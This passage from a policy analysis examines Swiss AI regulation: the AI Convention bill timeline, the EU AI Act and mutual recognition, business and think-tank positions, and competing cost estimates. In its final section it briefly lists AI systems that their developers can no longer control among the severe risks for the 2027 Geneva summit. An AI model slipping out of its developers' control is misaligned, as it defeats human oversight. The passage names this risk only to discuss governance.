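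Extending the agreement to AI would require equivalent Swiss product rules and a new package of treaties with the EU. The package can enter into force in 2028 at the earliest, and in 2025 the Swiss government planned to submit it to parliament in March 2026. Under the EU's old timetable, Swiss manufacturers were almost certain to face a period of double assessment from August 2027. With the new date of August 2028, they could avoid it if everything goes to plan. Switzerland could amend its rules for lifts, toys and other products separately instead of passing a single AI law.

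The agreement makes little difference to the company in Zurich. The company can already assess its own hiring software, so an extension might at most save it the cost of a representative.

### From signature to consultation

Albert Rösti, the Federal Councillor responsible for communications, signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. Parliament has yet to approve ratification, and voters can demand a referendum on it. The justice ministry was to prepare a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a summary by the Bern University of Applied Sciences.

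The draft is a few months late. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report, and OFCOM announced that the consultation would take place in spring 2027. The Federal Office of Justice is writing the bill with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. It will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

The inclusion of transparency, supervision and risk assessment is unsurprising, because the overview had found that ratification would require new law in those areas. Non-discrimination could mean a modest duty for public bodies to test their software for bias, or a new right for individuals, such as an applicant with a foreign surname. The list does not specify which, or whether the supervisors will be able to impose penalties. Legal remedies, where the analysis also found Swiss law inadequate, are not listed separately,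 though the bill may deal with them under another heading.

OFCOM also published two documents in October as part of the non-binding work. One surveys federal agencies' current and planned work on AI in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It offers model passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for agreeing on the text.

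Such codes can take effect long before a law does, and an industry can revise them quickly when the technology changes. But an employer that does not want to tell applicants about its ranking program can decline to sign. OFCOM is also meant to produce a plan for the other voluntary measures, including industry standards and talks with individual sectors. Mondaq's *Switzerland Outlines Regulatory Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a legal briefing on the 2025 decision, gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for that plan as well.

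A consultation that opens in spring 2027 will probably run into the summer, and the Federal Council then has to evaluate the replies and revise the bill. Switzerland elects a new parliament in October 2027, so the new parliament will almost certainly be the one to vote on the bill, and the law is unlikely to take effect before 2029. By then, if the EU keeps to its timetable, the Zurich company will have been following the EU's high-risk rules for its customers in Munich for more than a year.

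## 2023 to 2026: Avenir Suisse's case on AI rules and the replies to it

Avenir Suisse does not appear to have published a position on the EU AI Act, the AI Convention or the Federal Council's decision of February 2025. It may have commented in passing, in French or on a podcast, but its main texts on AI are about jobs and taxes. Readers can only infer its view of AI law from its writing on related subjects. Others, above all economiesuisse, have made most of the arguments one would expect from a liberal think tank.

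### The nearest texts

Avenir Suisse lists its English-language texts on digital policy from 2019 to April 2024 on its website. They deal with banks, gambling, the media and much else, but none is about AI rules. These come closest:

| Date | Authors | Title | Position or question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | Marco Salvi | *Artificial Intelligence and the Telephone Operator* | What the history of switchboard operators suggests about the future of work |
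| April 2020 | Jürg Müller, Basil Ammann | *What a 5G Moratorium Would Mean for Switzerland* | The fight against modernising the mobile network is irrational |
| October 2021 | Corina Gall, Céline Neuenschwander | *Open the Digital Frontiers* | The EU's digital single market creates opportunities, but what about Switzerland? |
| June 2022 | Patrick Leisibach | *Let's Not Thwart Flexible Work Arrangements* | It is better to seize the opportunities of platform work than to fight change |
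| April 2023 | Lukas Schmid, Patrick Leisibach | *Taxes in the Age of Chatbots* | Automation does not mean the tax system needs reinventing |

Most of these texts oppose treating a technology differently just because it is new, as does the later advice against an AI tax. Applied to AI law, that view would favour amending existing statutes over writing a new one. But someone can consistently oppose a moratorium, which stops a technology altogether, and accept a duty to tell job applicants about ranking software, which does not. In the 2021 text, however, Avenir Suisse wants Swiss companies to benefit from the EU's digital market, which gives it a reason to care whether Swiss rules fit European ones.

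In a column on regulation in general, announced in Avenir Suisse's *Newsletter Nr. 14/2026* (2026), Patricia Schafer argues that Switzerland keeps adding rules and hardly ever removes any, and that good intentions will not change this. She wants parliament to hold a regular "spring clean" of outdated rules, an idea that had by then reached the National Council. The column was not about AI, but the proposal would suit an AI law rather well. A duty that makes sense for the hiring software of 2026 may be pointless five years later, and a fixed review date would force parliament to reconsider it. However, companies would have to invest in compliance without knowing how long the duty would last.

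One can only guess why Avenir Suisse has said so little. It may have had less to attack because the Federal Council chose a route that a liberal think tank could broadly accept. Its staff have also kept returning to the subject of employment. *KI übernimmt*, a mailing from July 2026, asks in its title whether we are running out of work.

### How Avenir Suisse argues about EU law

The best evidence of how Avenir Suisse might judge the EU AI Act is its analysis of the EU's sustainability reporting directive, which requires companies to publish detailed information about their effects on the environment and society. The Federal Council wanted to adopt the directive, but Michele Salvi and Philippe Güttinger opposed this in September 2025. According to the summary in Avenir Suisse's *Swiss Insights (09/2025)* (2025), they argued that adoption would mean much more bureaucracy and cost Swiss companies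 hundreds of millions of francs. They added that Switzerland should reconsider because even the EU now had doubts about its own rules.

Later events have supported the point about the EU's doubts. The EU had already postponed many companies' reporting duties by two years in April 2025, and it later limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A country that had copied the original text would have had to revise its law or keep stricter rules than the EU.

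Much of this reasoning also applies to AI. If Switzerland had copied the AI Act in 2025, it would have faced the same choice in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties and lightened some others. Waiting does little harm to a small country while a larger neighbour is still correcting its own law, and it lets the small country see which duties survive.

The parallel is weaker on substance. The EU exempted most companies from the reporting directive, but it kept the core duties of the AI Act and gave companies more time, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. That is a reason to copy the Act later or in part, but little reason to think its aims are mistaken. Market access also matters more for AI. A Swiss manufacturer can sell a lift in Munich without a Swiss sustainability reporting law, but equivalent Swiss rules on AI in products could one day spare it a second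 assessment. An analysis of the AI Act would have to weigh that benefit against the bureaucracy.

The argument also has little bearing on the AI Convention. The reporting directive prescribes in detail what a company must publish, while the Convention lets each state decide how to implement it. Someone who objects to detailed EU law could therefore support ratifying the Convention and still oppose the AI Act. Whether Avenir Suisse takes this position is unknown.

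### What AI rules would cost

Salvi and Güttinger roughly estimated the cost of the reporting directive, but Avenir Suisse has not published a comparable figure for AI rules, and OFCOM could not estimate one for Switzerland. Two large figures from elsewhere have been used instead.

The smaller figure comes from *KI-Standort Schweiz* (2024), which PwC produced with economiesuisse and Swico, the Swiss digital industry association. It estimates that CHF 28 billion of value added over ten years is at stake if Switzerland fails to create a smart framework for AI. Both associations campaign for light regulation, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

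Spread evenly over the decade, CHF 28 billion is 2.8 billion a year, or about a third of one percent of Swiss economic output. Nearly all of this loss would have to come from AI that companies adopt late or never, because compliance costs are too small to account for most of it. The European Commission's old estimate put these costs at up to about 10 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, so Swiss companies would have to invest CHF 280 billion in such systems over the decade for compliance to cost 28 billion.

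Rules can have that effect, since a company that is unsure whether its software counts as high-risk may decide not to build it. But PwC estimates the value added by AI in one chapter and discusses regulation only in later chapters, which compare jurisdictions and sketch scenarios for Switzerland. The calculation is therefore better evidence of what AI might be worth than of how much a particular duty would reduce that value. PwC also does not treat fewer rules as the obvious way to more growth. It calls the scenario in which Switzerland keeps its present law "standstill", and in another scenario parliament amends individual statutes.

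The larger number, CHF 80 to 85 billion a year, comes from a study that Google commissioned from Implement Consulting Group. Swissinfo reports that Erich Herzog of economiesuisse cited it when arguing for a framework based on principles. Implement estimated how much more people could produce with generative AI, added the value of the other work they could do in the time it saves, and assumed that companies adopt the technology widely over about ten years. The result is roughly a tenth of Swiss economic output.

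That is about thirty times PwC's annual average, but Implement estimated the total gain, under favourable conditions, from a technology that its client sells, whereas PwC estimated the loss from getting the framework wrong. Neither figure isolates the effect of regulation. A study that did so would have to hold the technology constant and compare companies that face a given rule with similar companies that do not. Until the EU's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, any figure for the damage is a forecast. After that, such a comparison will be possible, because some Swiss developers sell in the EU and others only at home.

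The innovation argument does not depend on these numbers and is most convincing when applied to small companies. Suppose the documentation for a hiring program costs CHF 60,000 whether the developer has ten customers or a thousand. A large developer can spread that cost over many sales, while a start-up may have to give up the product. Avenir Suisse has long wanted to spare small companies paperwork. In 2021 Jürg Müller and Basil Ammann proposed a "digital micro-company", a new legal form meant to make things easier for businesses. But most small companies use AI rather than develop it, and a duty to inform applicants would cost them very little. Parliament could also exempt small developers from part of the documentation, as the EU has done, and still protect applicants.

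### Compatible with the EU, but not a copy

The association economiesuisse responded to the Federal Council's decision the same day with *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, which rejected the AI Act as a model. The association feared that strict or detailed rules would slow innovation and put companies at a disadvantage against competitors in less regulated countries. But it also wanted Swiss rules to be compatible with foreign ones, especially the EU's, to avoid new trade barriers. Two days later, the Swiss Bankers Association took much the same position in *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025), welcoming the reliance on technology-neutral principles and calling for international compatibility.

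How far these wishes conflict depends on what "compatible" means. Swiss law could easily use the same definition of an AI system as the EU, because the Convention and the AI Act both draw on the OECD's definition. It could also accept the documents that a developer has already prepared for the EU. The company in Zurich would then do its paperwork once, and a competitor that sells only in Switzerland would not have to follow the AI Act. This would avoid new barriers, which is all economiesuisse asked for.

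It would not affect the barriers that the AI Act itself creates. Removing those for lifts and other products under the mutual recognition agreement would require Swiss rules equivalent to the EU's, so the association cannot have both that benefit and Swiss freedom to set different rules.

SIX, the company that runs the Swiss stock exchange, comes closer to acknowledging the trade-off. Its September 2025 policy paper, *AI Regulation in Switzerland*, proposes putting the Convention into effect through targeted legislation, strengthening the sectoral approach, aligning with the EU "where feasible" and having industry regulate itself through best practices. The sectoral approach works well in SIX's own sector, where the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, already supervises banks and insurers and in December 2024 told them what it expects of their risk management for AI. The Federal Council's *AI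 regulation* (2025), the official announcement of the February decision, gives healthcare and transport as examples of sectors where regulatory work will continue, and these also have specialised authorities. No comparable authority supervises recruitment, so job applicants gain little from a sectoral approach.

The lawyer Gabriel Meier goes further and advises Switzerland to align closely with the AI Act, according to Swissinfo. The best reason is that many Swiss developers have to follow the Act anyway, so a Swiss law would add little cost for them if it imposed the same duties rather than a second set of rules. Swiss applicants would also get the explanation that applicants in Munich can demand.

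However, close alignment would burden companies that never sell abroad, and Switzerland would be copying rules that it had no vote on and that the EU may change again. Some in the industry dislike the EU's whole approach. Swissinfo quotes Urs Hölzle, a Swiss-American computer scientist and Google Fellow, as saying that the EU is "stuck in a defensive mindset". Google also paid for the larger of the two estimates, so the remark and the estimate are not independent evidence.

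The Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) raises a more technical objection. Its *Regulation meets innovation* describes how the two European standards organisations shortened their usual procedure so that the standards for the AI Act would be ready by the end of 2026. Members of the committee that writes the standards protested that this endangered the principle of consensus. The academy concludes that Switzerland should regulate by sector as far as possible, base any AI law on established international standards and not pass rules that nobody can implement.

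The academy has a point about bias testing. A developer needs to know which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable, and a law that leaves both open is likely to lead to years of litigation. But an employer can tell applicants that software ranked them, or have a person review a rejection, without any technical standard. Parliament could introduce such duties first and add the technical ones once the standards exist. A sectoral approach would also need standards, since a rule on bias in medical software raises the same questions as a rule on bias in hiring.

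### Whether existing law is enough

Some in Switzerland doubt that much new law on AI is needed. In *KI in der Schweiz* (December 2023), the association economiesuisse warned against stifling the opportunities of AI with hasty or excessive regulation. It accepted only selective changes to existing laws, and argued that if Switzerland did not allow the potential of AI to be used, other countries would use it and Switzerland would become less attractive to business. Swico took a similar view in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024), arguing that Swiss law already largely covers the misuse of AI. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, a law professor at the University of Zurich, sees no present need for rules like the EU's.

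Swico is right that existing law covers much of the misuse of AI. Someone who uses a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner commits fraud, however the voice was made. The Federal Office of Justice likewise found that criminal and liability law mostly work for AI. The hiring program is a harder case because it can discriminate without anyone having misused it, and a rejected woman can hardly prove that it did. The government's legal analysis, which came seven months after Swico's paper, is more thorough and identified gaps in transparency and legal remedies.

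Vokinger's view is easier to reconcile with the analysis, because one can see no need for EU-style rules and still want parliament to close particular gaps. The Federal Council decided on roughly that approach.

Angela Müller, who heads the Swiss branch of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is among the best-known advocates of AI regulation in Europe. In Heimann's interview for the news site Watson, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, she rejects the idea that AI is an unstoppable force of nature. The headline attributes Switzerland's slow progress to "intensive lobbying".

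Business associations lobbied and largely got what they asked for. The Federal Council rejected the AI Act as a model, preferred sectoral changes and added voluntary measures, each of which economiesuisse or Swico had wanted. Business did not get everything, since the bill will contain binding rules. The outcome is consistent with Angela Müller's explanation, but also with a centre-right government that already held these views.

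Delay by itself is weak evidence of lobbying, because Swiss legislation is slow even when few people oppose its aim. The Federal Council sent the last full revision of the Data Protection Act out for comment in December 2016, and it took effect in September 2023. If the AI law takes effect in 2029, it will have taken about two years from the start of consultation, which would be quick by comparison. The period before the consultation was slower, lasting more than three years from the first mandate in November 2023. Lobbying may have lengthened it, but so did coordinating some 25 federal agencies and waiting to see how the EU's law developed. Avenir Suisse seems to have played no visible role in this process.

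### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

Until 2026 the Swiss debate was mostly about discrimination, market access and jobs. That autumn, national councillors from all parliamentary groups asked for global AI risks to be the top priority at the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. Such risks usually include AI that helps someone build a biological weapon, large automated cyberattacks, and systems that their developers can no longer control. The parties disagree about most questions of regulation, so support from every group is unusual.

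The Federal Council was less receptive and opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe risks. If both chambers of parliament pass the motion, the government must act on it despite its opposition. The Federal Council's position fits what Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, had said in July. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026), he considers international governance of AI a good thing if it is "minimal".

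Rösti's condition leaves room for a narrow treaty, since an agreement covering only the gravest dangers from the most powerful models could be minimal in scope and still strict. The practical objection is that the United States and China, where most of these models come from, would have to take part, and Switzerland can do little to make them. As host, however, Switzerland can influence the agenda, which takes far less effort than negotiating a treaty.

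The sectoral approach is weakest here, because a rule for hospitals or railways does not reach a developer in California whose model could help someone attack both. The EU AI Act addresses this by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. Switzerland could copy those provisions without the rest of the Act, but on its own it would have little leverage over foreign developers, and few if any Swiss developers build such models. International rules are therefore more useful.

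Avenir Suisse does not seem to have addressed these risks. Its texts on AI discuss the technology in terms of jobs, productivity and taxes, and the study by Schnell and Salvi makes recommendations only on those subjects. Jürg Müller's principle that each task belongs at the level best able to carry it out seems to favour international rules here, since no canton or country can on its own contain a dangerous model that anyone can use over the internet. A liberal might still object that a new international authority would be hard to hold to account and even harder to abolish.
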